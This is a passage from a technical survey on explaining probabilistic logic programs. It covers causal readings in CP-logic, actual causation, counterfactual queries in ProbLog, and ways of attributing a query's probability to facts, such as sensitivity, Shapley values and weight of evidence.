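For a program to answer such questions, its author has to commit to a causal reading of the rules. Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), in *CP-logic*, supply one. They read each rule as a probabilistic causal law: the condition causes an event, and the event has one of the outcomes in the head of the rule, each with its stated probability. Their example has Mary throwing a rock at a window with probability 0.5 and John always throwing one:

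```
0.5::throws(mary).
throws(john).
0.8::break :- throws(mary).
0.6::break :- throws(john).
```

These laws describe a process in which every statement starts out false and the laws apply one after another, each at most once, until no more can apply. The possible courses of events form a *probability tree*, which branches wherever a law has more than one outcome. The branch in which Mary throws and hits, and John hits too, has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probabilities of all the branches in which the window breaks add up to 0.76.

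The laws don't determine whether Mary or John goes first, so there are several trees. Vennekens and colleagues prove that all trees for the same laws give the same probabilities for the final outcomes, and that these probabilities match the usual semantics of logic programs. The causal reading therefore changes what a rule means without changing any success probability. Under this reading, a rule from the warning light to the pump is false, even if it never gives a wrong probability.

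Under this reading, a statement is also false by default and stays false until something makes it true. *Actual causation in CP-logic* (Vennekens, 2011) compares this to a detective who asks why the victim is dead but not why the victim was alive before. The detective's program should therefore contain the statement "dead", with laws for poison and gunshots. If it contained "alive" instead, death would be the default and life would need a cause.

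### Who broke the bottle?

Causal laws describe what tends to cause what, while *actual causation* concerns what caused what on a particular occasion. In the standard test case, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock would break it with probability 0.9 and Billy's with probability 0.8. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle.

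Almost everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle. The obvious counterfactual test implies that she didn't, because Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

Vennekens repairs the test with a simple thought: nothing can cause what is already the case. To check whether C caused E in a story $b$:

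1. Find the moment when E became true.
2. Discard each law that had not yet applied by then but still could have.
3. Make every remaining law that did apply produce the outcome it actually had.
4. Prevent C, and work out whether E can still happen. If it can't, C caused E.

If $T'$ stands for the laws left after the discarding, the condition is

$$P_{((T')^{b})^{\neg C}}(E)=0,$$

where the superscript $b$ fixes the actual outcomes and $\neg C$ removes C.

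The law about Billy's rock had not yet applied when the bottle shattered, so it is removed. That leaves only the law about Suzy's rock, with its outcome fixed as a hit. The bottle now stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused it to shatter. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it.

The best-known rival account, which Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005, uses a system of equations that doesn't represent the order of events. To get the right verdict, they add variables for whose rock hits and an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. Vennekens objects that the order of arrival is part of the story and shouldn't be included in the general laws of rock-throwing. If Billy's rock had arrived first, Halpern and Pearl would need a different model, while CP-logic needs only a different branch of the tree.

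Vennekens also considers an assassin who decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard then adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. In CP-logic, death became impossible when the assassin decided against the poisoning, so the bodyguard's later action is irrelevant. Vennekens concedes that the CP-logic definition cannot handle Halpern and Pearl's example of a railway switch, where the normal state of a variable changes halfway through the story.

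A bigger practical drawback is that the method needs to know the order of events, which a possible world does not record. If only the final state is known, Vennekens calls C a *possible* cause when it is a cause in some order of events, and a *certain* cause when it is a cause in every order. For the bottle, both throws are possible causes and neither is certain. The smokers program does not specify the order either, so the same is true of Ann's stress and Bob's stress as causes of Carl's smoking in the world where both are stressed and all the influences hold. If stress made Bob smoke and Carl followed before Ann had any effect on Bob, then Bob's stress caused Carl's smoking. If Ann influenced Bob first and Carl followed before Bob's stress had any effect, then Ann's stress caused it.

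### Rival definitions in one scheme

Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, show that several definitions of actual causation differ only in which laws they ignore as irrelevant and which they hold to their actual outcomes. The remaining laws are applied again with their original probabilities. C is then a cause of E if, without C, E *might* not have happened. This is looser than the 2011 test, which required E to become impossible. It also gives a degree of causation, which is the probability that E would not have happened without C.

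Their main example is a crowded murder. An assassin poisons the victim's meal, and the victim dies just before dessert. A second murderer had already poisoned the dessert. A backup would have stepped in with probability $r$ if the assassin had failed to act. The second murderer had a probability $q$ of acting. Four definitions then disagree about how far the assassin caused the death:

| Definition | Assassin's degree of causation | With r = 0.5 and q = 0.2 | Who broke the bottle? |
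|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 1 | Suzy |
| Beckers and Vennekens' own, from 2012 | 1 − r | 0.5 | Suzy |
| Hall's, from 2007 | (1 − r)(1 − q) | 0.4 | Both |
| Dependence | 0 | 0 | Neither |

*Dependence* is the plain counterfactual test. It gives the assassin no share of the blame, because the poisoned dessert would have killed the victim anyway. *Production* includes only the laws that actually led to the death. The 2012 definition also includes the backup, because the assassin's act kept the backup from acting, but it leaves out the dessert, which came too late. Hall's definition, as Beckers and Vennekens adapt it to probabilities, includes the second murderer too, but with that murderer's decision made afresh.

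The verdicts on the bottle follow from applying the same four definitions to Suzy and Billy. Under Hall's definition both are causes, because the outcome of each throw is left to chance again. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy might have missed, and if Billy had not thrown, Suzy might have missed. It is strange to say that a throw might have missed when it actually hit.

Beckers and Vennekens do not choose one definition as the best. They think the definitions suit different questions, such as who is responsible or how to prevent murders. That seems right for the murder, where a judge and a police chief could reasonably want different numbers. It is less convincing for the bottle, where two of the four answers contradict what nearly everyone would say. If a tool prints "caused by" without naming its definition, the reader has to guess which of these numbers it has computed.

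### If Bob had not been stressed

A counterfactual query returns a probability and does not label anything a cause. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023) added such queries to ProbLog in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, following Pearl's three-step procedure: condition on what happened, intervene, and recompute. An example is the probability that Carl, who smokes, would still smoke if Bob had not been stressed.

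*Condition.* Keep only the five worlds in which Carl smokes, and divide their probabilities by their total, 0.2448.

*Intervene.* In each of the five worlds, make Bob's stress false and leave the other facts as they are.

*Recompute.* Apply the rules again and see where Carl still smokes:

| World | Probability given that Carl smokes | Does Carl smoke without Bob's stress? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob stressed, no influence from Ann | 0.706 | No |
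| Only Bob stressed, no influence from Ann | 0.176 | No |
| Ann and Bob stressed, Ann influences Bob | 0.078 | Yes |
| Only Bob stressed, Ann influences Bob | 0.020 | No |
| Only Ann stressed, Ann influences Bob | 0.020 | Yes |

The worlds marked "yes" have an original probability of 0.0192 + 0.0048 = 0.024, so the answer is

$$\frac{0.024}{0.2448}\approx 0.098.$$

Eliminating Bob's stress *without* first observing that Carl smokes gives 0.024, about a quarter of the previous result. The observation raises the probability because Carl smokes only if Bob influences him, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether Ann would have got Bob to smoke. Eliminating Ann's stress after the same observation gives 0.24/0.2448, or 0.98. So Carl would very probably not have smoked without Bob's stress, but almost certainly would have without Ann's.

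Most of the 0.098 comes from the world in which both routes were open, a case of possible pre-emption. Bob's stress may well have been the actual cause there, but the query treats it as making no difference, just as the plain counterfactual test does not count Suzy as a cause. The query is a good guide to what would have changed the outcome, but not to who was responsible.

Existing systems could not answer such queries directly. In an example from Kiesel and colleagues, a sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. The query is for the probability that the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off. If one switches the sprinkler off in the program, the observation that it is on has probability zero, so one cannot condition on it. The correct answer is 0.1. The sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, so the observation reveals the season, and in those months it rains with probability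 0.1. Switching the sprinkler off without any observation would give 0.35, because it could then also be autumn or winter, when it rains with probability 0.6.

Their solution, the *twin network* method, puts two copies of the rules in one program, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The copies share the probabilistic facts. For Carl, a simplified version is:

```
0.8::stress(ann).
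0.8::stress(bob).
0.3::influences(bob,carl).
0.1::influences(ann,bob).

seen(bob) :- stress(bob).
seen(bob) :- influences(ann,bob), stress(ann).
seen(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), seen(bob).

alt(bob) :- influences(ann,bob), stress(ann).
alt(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), alt(bob).

evidence(seen(carl)).
query(alt(carl)).
```

Here "seen" means "smokes in fact" and "alt" means "would smoke if Bob were not stressed". The second copy omits the rule from Bob's stress. Any system that can handle evidence can run this program and will return 0.098.

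Kiesel and colleagues prove that the method agrees with Pearl's theory and with earlier work on counterfactuals in CP-logic. The agreement with Pearl holds only if the facts determine every other statement uniquely, even after an intervention. Programs without loops always meet this condition, but the asthma program, which has a loop between John and Rose, does not. The method still returns a number for such programs, but Kiesel and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret that number.

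They also measured how well the method scales on random networks of up to about 250 nodes, in which a traveller tries to reach a goal without falling into a trap. Each query had a limit of 30 minutes. Compiling the whole program into a diagram at once solved many more queries than building diagrams for the individual statements and then combining them. With the slower approach, the average time rose from about 500 seconds to the 30-minute limit as the networks became more tangled. Observing that something was true often helped the faster approach a great deal, because it could discard the worlds that didn't fit the observation before compiling.

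### Single-world programs

Copying the rules roughly doubles the program's size. Habib, Belle and He (2026) try to use only one copy in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*. They delete the rules that establish the statement to be changed. Wherever another rule uses that statement as a condition, they replace it with a new statement that has the imposed value. All other rules stay the same, and the evidence and the query both apply to this one program.

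On random networks like those of Kiesel and colleagues, with up to five observations and five interventions, their programs took on average about 65% as long as the twin networks. The dependencies in the compiled programs were also less tangled.

However, the published algorithm does not always answer the same question, because it conditions on the evidence *after* making the change. For Carl, it considers only worlds in which he smokes even though Bob is not stressed, so it gives the probability that he smokes as 1, not 0.098. The method works when the evidence doesn't depend on the changed statement. If the observation were that Ann is stressed, for example, it would correctly find that Carl would smoke with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 had Bob not been stressed. The paper's correctness proof keeps separate statements for the evidence and the intervention, which brings back the two copies.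 The 35% saving is therefore useful for the simpler queries, but it does not show that one copy is enough for questions like the one about Carl.

Habib and colleagues also object, more philosophically, that a twin network relies on assumptions about two worlds that no experiment can observe together. The figure of 0.098 depends on the assumption that Ann would have had the same influence on Bob if he had been calm, but her influence may work only on people under stress. We can observe how calm people respond to Ann, but we can't observe Bob both stressed and calm at the same moment.

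### When rules carry causal knowledge

Two papers from 2026 examine when a program can justifiably be read causally. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* starts from the principle that an intervention should affect only what is downstream of it. Programs satisfy this principle if they are *stratified*, meaning that no statement depends on its own negation through a loop. The smokers program satisfies it because it has no negation. The asthma program also satisfies it, despite having a loop.

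Other programs can fail. In the paper's example, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. Each answers the door if the other doesn't. It is Halloween, and the callers, Martina and Lukas, get a single chocolate bar if Anna answers. Either of them eats it if the other doesn't. When both hosts hear the bell, there are three possible outcomes:

- Kilian answers.
- Anna answers and Martina eats the chocolate.
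- Anna answers and Lukas eats the chocolate.

The usual semantics for such programs gives these outcomes equal weight, and Anna answers the door with probability 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat chocolate, one outcome disappears and the probability that Anna answers drops to 5/12, even though the causal order settles who answers before who eats. The paper proposes a semantics that follows this order, which makes the probability 5/12 whether or not Martina decides against eating chocolate.

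The other paper, *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), is about programs learned from data. If patients on a certain drug tend to have high blood pressure, the drug may raise blood pressure, high blood pressure may lead doctors to prescribe the drug, or an underlying illness may cause both. The paper works out when the probability distribution is enough to determine the direction of causation.

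They start from a known result about Bayesian networks. When two independent causes share an effect, learning about the effect makes the causes dependent, as Bob's stress and Ann's influence became once somebody saw Carl smoking. No other arrangement of the arrows between three such variables produces this pattern, so it shows which way the arrows point. The direction of a single link between two variables can't be identified this way.

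Rules about many individuals give extra help in finding the direction of causation, if one assumes that it is always the same between two given properties. Suppose intelligence is linked to passing exams, and each student takes several courses, with correlated results. If passing caused intelligence, these results would be independent causes of one effect, so intelligence must be the cause. By the assumption, the same direction holds for students who take only one course. Wurm and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when influence runs both ways over time, as with an illness that leaves people resistant to catching it again.

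The method requires that every rule have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and that the independencies in the data result from the structure of the program rather than coincidence. Rules that always hold tend to violate the second condition as well. These requirements exclude the pump and its light, as well as the smokers program as written. Rules that always hold are so common in logic programming that, for most programs, someone who knows the subject will still have to supply the causal direction.

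### If the modeller is wrong

A causal explanation is thus only as good as the rules behind it. This is true of any derivation, but causal errors are harder to catch. A wrong probability will eventually produce a mismatch with the data, whereas a program with a reversed rule can fit the data perfectly, as in the example of the pump and its light, and still produce explanations that reverse cause and effect.

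The causal reading at least allows a different kind of test for the error. If the light drives the pump, the pump will stop when someone removes the bulb. A modeller who cannot run the experiment can still represent the doubt, because Chajewska and Halpern allow probabilities over causal structures as well as over facts. If each direction had a weight of one half, the probability that the pump keeps running without the bulb would be 0.25, halfway between the two programs' answers.

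Experiments of this kind cannot settle every question about actual causes. Suppose that Suzy and Billy never miss. One model has two laws, "the bottle breaks if Suzy throws" and "the bottle breaks if Billy throws". Another has a single law, "the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws". Both models give the same results for every probability, intervention and counterfactual query. Yet when both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, Vennekens' definition counts Suzy as the cause in the two-law model and nobody as a cause in the single-law model, because the single law would still have applied if Suzy had not thrown. Choosing between the models requires knowing that each rock breaks the bottle by a separate mechanism, which one learns by watching rocks hit bottles.

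If nobody can confirm that the rules run from cause to effect, a tool can still present the chain of inference as an explanation of why the program reached its conclusion. For example, "The program assigns a high probability to a storm because the barometer is falling" is true whatever causes storms.

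## Explanation as contribution: which facts and observations set the probability

To explain why the answer is 0.2448 and not 0.1 or 0.6, we have to show how much each fact and each observation contributes to it. A chain of inference shows only how Carl could come to smoke, and a causal account shows only what made him smoke.

### How far one fact can move the answer

The simplest measure compares the answer when a fact certainly holds with the answer when it certainly doesn't. The *sensitivity* of a query $q$ to a fact $f$ is

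$$S_f(q)=P(q \mid f \text{ true})-P(q \mid f \text{ false}).$$

For Carl's smoking, this gives:

| Fact | Its probability | P(Carl smokes) if true | P(Carl smokes) if false | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| influences(bob,carl) | 0.3 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.816 |
| stress(bob) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.276 |
| influences(ann,bob) | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| stress(ann) | 0.8 | 0.246 | 0.24 | 0.006 |

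In a program without negation, the sensitivity is also the probability that the answer depends on the fact. Whether Carl smokes depends on Ann's stress only if Ann influences Bob, Bob isn't stressed himself and Bob influences Carl, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. With negation, a sensitivity can be negative. In the covid program, for example, vaccination lowers p1's probability of having covid by about 0.013.

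As long as the other facts keep their probabilities, the answer is a straight-line function of the fact's own probability $p_f$:

$$P(q)=P(q\mid f\text{ false})+p_f\,S_f(q).$$

A user can therefore work out the effect of changing one probability without rerunning the program. Halving the probability of Bob's stress to 0.4 lowers Carl's probability of smoking by 0.4 × 0.276 = 0.1104, to 0.1344. This method doesn't work for two changes at once, because changing one fact's probability alters the sensitivities to the others.

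### The P3 system

In *Provenance for Probabilistic Logic Programs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2020) present P3, a debugging system built around this measure, which they call influence. P3 handles ProbLog-like programs without negation. It treats an uncertain rule like an uncertain fact, so rules have sensitivities too.

While a program runs, P3 records its *provenance*, meaning which rule produced each conclusion and from which premises. To do this, it adds two bookkeeping rules for each rule of the program. It then assembles the query's lineage from the record, leaving out any derivation that uses a statement to derive itself. Leaving these out can't change the probability, because a shorter derivation without the loop works in every world where the circular one does.

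P3 then answers four types of query:

- An *explanation query* returns a graph of all the derivations.
- A *derivation query* returns a smaller set of derivations whose combined probability is within a chosen error of the full answer.
- An *influence query* ranks facts and rules by sensitivity.
- A *modification query* looks for the smallest total change in probabilities that would bring the answer to a target.

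To estimate a probability, P3 draws random settings of the facts and counts how often the lineage is true. For a derivation query, it can drop the least probable derivations until it reaches the error limit. This may not give the smallest adequate set, which is NP-hard to find. For a modification query, P3 changes the most influential fact as far as necessary or possible, then moves on to the next. This may not give the smallest change either.

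One of the test programs computes the probability that two people in a network of Bitcoin traders trust each other, directly or through others. For persons 1 and 6, the probability was about 0.35. The most influential fact was that person 6 trusts person 2, with a sensitivity of 0.51, because the only path of trust from 6 to 1 starts with that link. To raise the probability to 0.7, P3 made two links certain and raised a third from 0.9 to 0.93, a total change of 0.58. Changing links in a random order required a total change of 1.36.

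In another test, these queries helped find a mistake. A program that answers questions about photographs identified a building with a cross on it as a barn. The derivations showed that the program's word-similarity scores put "cross" closer to "barn" (0.30) than to "church" (0.09). An influence query then identified the similarity of "church" and "cross" as the fact to correct, and a modification query gave 0.51 as a suggested new value. A user who saw only the most probable proof of "barn" would have had no reason to look at that score.

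On samples of 50 to 500 traders, keeping the record took less than 10% of the running time on average. In a smaller test, allowing an error of 0.1% halved the number of derivations, and allowing 10% removed about 99.8% of them. Computing the influence of every fact took 9.6 seconds, or 0.85 seconds with four graphics processors. With an error limit below 2%, the five most influential facts stayed in the same order.

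The paper's introductory example gives the probability that Ben knows Elena as 0.18, which is the sum of the probabilities of two overlapping proofs, an error that earlier sections warned about. The correct figure is 0.164. The mistake also affects the paper's advice, since the recommended change to one rule is meant to raise the probability above 0.5 but would raise it only to 0.46.

### The Shapley value of a fact

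Sensitivity can miss the contribution of redundant facts. If a conclusion follows from either of two certain facts, removing one of them doesn't change the conclusion's probability, so both have a sensitivity of zero. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a group of researchers who write all their papers together. Removing any one researcher leaves the group's citation count unchanged, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody contributed.

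They measure contributions with the *Shapley value*, a formula from the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members, which is also popular for explaining black-box models. Here the members are facts. A set of facts earns 1 if it makes the query true and 0 otherwise. For a set $F$ of $n$ facts, the value of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Sh}(f)=\sum_{B\subseteq F\setminus\{f\}}\frac{|B|!\,(n-|B|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(q(B\cup\{f\})-q(B)\big).$$

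A fact's Shapley value can be understood by starting with no facts and adding them one at a time in random order. In a program without negation, the value is the probability that the query becomes true when that fact is added.

Carl's four facts can arrive in 24 orders:

- Ann's stress completes a proof only if both influences have arrived and Bob's stress has not. This happens in 2 orders, so its value is 2/24 = 1/12.
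- Ann's influence on Bob also completes a proof in 2 orders, for a value of 1/12.
- Bob's stress has to arrive after his influence on Carl but before Ann's two facts have both arrived as well. That leaves 6 orders, for a value of 1/4.
- Bob's influence on Carl completes a proof in the other 14 orders, for a value of 7/12.

Ann's influence and her stress have the same Shapley value, although the probability that Carl smokes is eight times as sensitive to her influence as to her stress. The Shapley value ignores the program's probabilities and treats the two facts equally because each contributes only when the other is present, so swapping them leaves the lineage unchanged. Sensitivity to her influence depends on the probability that she is stressed, which is 0.8, while sensitivity to her stress depends on the probability that her influence is present, which is only 0.1.

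The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only measure that satisfies four conditions. Interchangeable members get equal shares, members who never make a difference get nothing, the shares sum to the group's earnings, and shares from two separate games add up. For a yes-or-no query, the earnings are always 1, so the shares 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12 explain how Carl's smoking depends on the facts when all four are present, but not the number 0.2448.

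### Dividing the probability itself

Karmakar, Monet and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions*, bring the probabilities back. They compute the Shapley values separately in every possible world, using only the facts that hold there, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{ESh}(f)=\sum_{w\,:\,f\text{ true in }w}P(w)\,\mathrm{Sh}_w(f).$$

In the world where Bob is stressed and influences Carl while Ann plays no part, for example, Bob's two facts get 1/2 each. Over all five worlds where Carl smokes, the expected values are:

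| Fact | Expected Shapley value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| influences(bob,carl) | 0.1232 | 50.3% |
| stress(bob) | 0.1152 | 47.1% |
| influences(ann,bob) | 0.0032 | 1.3% |
| stress(ann) | 0.0032 | 1.3% |

The values sum to 0.2448, the query's success probability, as they always do when the query is false without any facts. The probabilities of ProbLog's mutually exclusive proofs also sum to the success probability, but the individual figures depend on which proof comes first. Averaging over every order removes that dependence.

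Ann's facts still tie, because they earn credit only in worlds where both of them hold, and there they split it equally.

### What the division costs

Computing Shapley values can be as hard as computing probabilities. Livshits and colleagues study queries that are lists of conditions, each about a different relation. For "Does some stressed person influence anyone?", the time needed to compute Shapley values grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Adding a condition on asthma, as in "Does some stressed person influence someone with asthma?", makes the computation hard. The person who influences must satisfy the conditions on stress and influence, the person influenced must satisfy those on influence and asthma, and these two lists overlap without either containing the other. Exactly the same kind of overlap makes a query's probability hard to compute in a *probabilistic database*,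 a collection of independent uncertain facts like those in a ProbLog program.

*The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Deutch and colleagues that for any yes-or-no query, including recursive ones, the Shapley values are easy to compute whenever the query's probability is. The survey leaves open whether the converse holds. For expected Shapley values, Karmakar and colleagues proved both directions, so dividing a probability among the facts is easy exactly when computing the probability is.

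"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time, even if the polynomial is large. The algorithm by Karmakar and colleagues works on circuits similar to decision diagrams, and the bound on its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of facts. It ran much faster than that bound suggests when they tested it on eight standard database queries with about 105,000 answers in total. Six queries took less than two seconds each, one took nine seconds and the slowest took 41.

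When exact values take too long to compute, averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate. This works for any query that is quick to evaluate, and it keeps the absolute error small. But an absolute error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for a fact whose value is 0.003, and a guarantee on the relative error is harder to get. Such a guarantee exists for non-recursive queries without negation. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can provide one for queries about paths of unlimited length, which resemble the chains of influence in the smokers program.

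### Is the Shapley value the right way to share?

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, argue that Shapley's conditions don't uniquely determine the Shapley value for yes-or-no queries. The condition on adding two games makes no sense there, because two true queries would have a combined value of 2, but no query can be worth more than 1. They also question why the shares should always sum to 1, a requirement that makes every fact's share change when one relevant fact is added.

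Suppose the modeller adds to the smokers program the missing fact that Carl himself may be stressed. This gives Carl a third way to start smoking and leaves the other two unchanged. The Shapley value of Bob's influence still drops from 0.58 to 0.20, and that of Bob's stress from 0.25 to 0.12. Bienvenu and colleagues construct a case in which deleting two facts reverses the ranking of two others, although neither deleted fact appears in a minimal sufficient set with either of them.

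Their alternative gives each minimal sufficient set one point and divides it equally among the facts in the set:

$$\mathrm{MS}(f)=\sum_{M\ni f}\frac{1}{|M|}.$$

Bob's influence gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, Bob's stress gets 1/2, and Ann's two facts get 1/3 each. Adding Carl's stress does not change these values. The formula is also easy to compute for every non-recursive query without negation, and *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) addresses queries with negative conditions.

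For a probabilistic program, though, the alternative has a serious drawback: it gives Ann's stress two thirds as much credit as Bob's, even though the route through Ann is only a tenth as probable. Multiplying each set's point by the set's probability would correct this, but the shares would then sum to 0.264, which counts the overlap between the proofs twice. The expected Shapley value is the better choice for explaining the number 0.2448.

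### How observations change a probability

An observation can change the probability of a fact, and a further observation can cancel that change. Observing that Carl smokes raises the probability that Ann influences Bob from 0.1 to about 0.118, because her influence is one way Carl could have come to smoke. If we then observe that Bob is stressed, the probability returns to 0.1. Bob's stress is enough to make him smoke, so Carl's smoking is no longer evidence that Ann influences Bob.

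This pattern is called *explaining away*. In Judea Pearl's standard example, retold in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, a ringing burglar alarm makes a burglary likely until the radio reports an earthquake that could have set it off.

Two causes of the same effect don't always compete, however. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the exact condition. For independent causes $A$ and $B$ of an observed effect $C$, learning $A$ makes $B$ less likely if

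$$P(C\mid A,B)\,P(C\mid \neg A,\neg B)<P(C\mid A,\neg B)\,P(C\mid \neg A,B).$$

For Bob's stress and Ann's influence, the left side is 0.3 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, so the two facts compete. For Ann's influence and Ann's stress, the left side is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 and the right side is 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576. Here the left side is larger, so each fact supports the other. Given that Carl smokes, learning that Ann is stressed raises the probability of her influence from 0.118 to 0.122.

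Evidence also complicates sensitivity, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities and so no longer changes linearly with a fact's probability. Given that Carl smokes, the probability that Ann influences Bob is 1 if Bob is certainly calm and 0.1 if he is certainly stressed, a difference of −0.9. But at the program's value of 0.8 for Bob's stress, the slope is only about −0.11. Without evidence, the difference and the slope would be equal, so a tool that explains conditional probabilities has to specify which one it reports.

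An observation can also make a fact irrelevant. The probability that Carl smokes is more sensitive to Bob's influence on him than to anything else. But once we observe that Carl smokes, the probability of that influence, as long as it isn't zero, has no effect on how likely Ann is to have influenced Bob, because it cancels out of the ratio that gives the conditional probability.

### The weight of evidence

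To measure what each observation contributes, one can use the *weight of evidence*, a quantity that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposes it for explanations. It compares the odds of a hypothesis $h$ before and after an observation $e$, where the odds are the probability that $h$ is true divided by the probability that it is false:

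$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(h\mid e)}{\mathrm{odds}(h)}=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}.$$

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Carl smokes with probability 0.288 if Ann influences Bob and 0.24 if she doesn't, so seeing Carl smoke multiplies the odds that Ann influences Bob by 1.2. The weight is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.182. The same observation multiplies the odds that Bob is stressed by 12.5, a weight of 2.53.

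The logarithm lets weights add up, provided that each one takes the earlier observations into account:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e_1\wedge e_2)=\mathrm{woe}(h:e_1)+\mathrm{woe}(h:e_2\mid e_1).$$

*The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) points to evidence that people combine logarithms of ratios more easily than probabilities or the ratios themselves. With these logarithms, explaining away becomes a sum. Carl's smoking adds 0.182 to the case for Ann's influence and Bob's stress subtracts 0.182, so the total is zero.

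But the individual weights depend on which observation comes first:

| Order of observations | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl smokes, then Bob is stressed | 0.182 | −0.182 | 0 |
| Bob is stressed, then Carl smokes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the user already knows that Bob is stressed, Carl's smoking is no evidence about Ann. The natural remedy is to present the observations in the order the user learned them, so that the weights show how the user's estimate should have changed. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would give Carl's smoking a weight of 0.091 and Bob's stress a weight of −0.091. Bob's stress would then appear to count against Ann's influence, although it is irrelevant on its own.

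Weights can also be infinite. For example, if Bob turns out to be calm, Carl could not be smoking without Ann's influence. A tool would do better to state in words that this observation makes Ann's influence certain.

### When the scores disagree

A user who gets a different ranking from each measure may wonder whether any of them means much. The game of lights, where the player wins with red and green or with blue and yellow, gives a clear case:

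| Light | Probability | Sensitivity | Shapley value | Expected Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.153 |
| green | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.153 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.25 | 0.123 |
| yellow | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.123 |

Green comes last by sensitivity and joint first by expected Shapley value. Both results are reasonable. Green is nearly always on, so it takes part in many wins, but it often has no red light to combine with, so changing its probability has little effect. Sensitivity is useful for deciding how to improve the player's chances, in this case by working on the red light, while expected Shapley values explain where the present chance of 0.552 comes from.

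Some disagreements show that a measure is weak. The *responsibility* of a fact is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts one must remove before removing that fact changes the answer. When all four facts about Carl hold, Bob's influence has responsibility 1 and the other three facts have 1/2 each, so Ann's stress gets the same score as Bob's. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) discusses a similar tie in an example with three routes between two points, where the direct link gets 1/3, the same as each link in a longer route.

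The *causal-effect score* breaks such ties. It is the sensitivity when every uncertain fact has probability 1/2, and it gives the direct link 0.656 and each link of the three-step route 0.094. The same 2020 paper acknowledges that the definition may look "ad hoc and arbitrary", a fair criticism because an ordinary database provides no reason to choose 1/2. A probabilistic program, however, supplies its own probabilities. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) extends the score to use them, and for independent facts the result is the sensitivity defined above. Despite its name, the score describes how a query's output depends on its input, and Azúa and Bertossi note that it isn't meant to model real-world causes.

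*Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) examines when a user can ignore the choice of measure. For some queries, responsibility and the causal-effect score never rank facts in conflicting orders, whatever the data. Conflicts can occur for other queries, and it matters crucially whether the database contains facts that the analysis takes for granted.

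### What a score leaves out

All the fact scores above depend only on the lineage and the probabilities so, like a list of facts, they are the same for the original smokers program and the variant in which Bob never smokes. A user who learns that Bob's stress has a sensitivity of 0.276 still doesn't know how that stress affects Carl.

One remedy is to score the steps as well as the facts. Forcing "Bob smokes" to be true instead of false raises Carl's probability by 0.3 in the original program but doesn't change it in the variant. Another remedy is to score whole chains of inference. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) does this for Bayesian networks and describes each step in words, including steps where one possible cause weakens the case for another. P3 also provides its derivation graph alongside its rankings. Readers can use such scores to see which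 parts of a long derivation deserve attention.

A harder problem is that dividing credit among facts that work only jointly is partly a convention. In the world where Bob is stressed and influences Carl, and Ann plays no part, the Shapley value gives half the credit to Bob's stress and half to his influence. Suppose the modeller splits the influence into two facts that must both hold: Bob meets Carl, and Bob offers him a cigarette. If their joint probability is still 0.3, Carl's chance of smoking doesn't change. But three facts now share the credit equally, so the influence gets two thirds of it instead of half. The sensitivity of Carl's chance of smoking to Bob's stress is 0.276 under either description.

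When facts affect the answer only in combination, scoring them as a set avoids having to divide the credit among them. The score that Azúa and Bertossi define in *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* also applies to sets of facts, comparing the answer when all of them hold with the answer when none does. For Ann's influence and Ann's stress together, that gives 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. A large program has far too many possible sets to score them all, so someone still has to choose which ones to score. The minimal sufficient sets are a sensible place to start, because they show which facts are needed together.

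## What an explanation must preserve to be faithful

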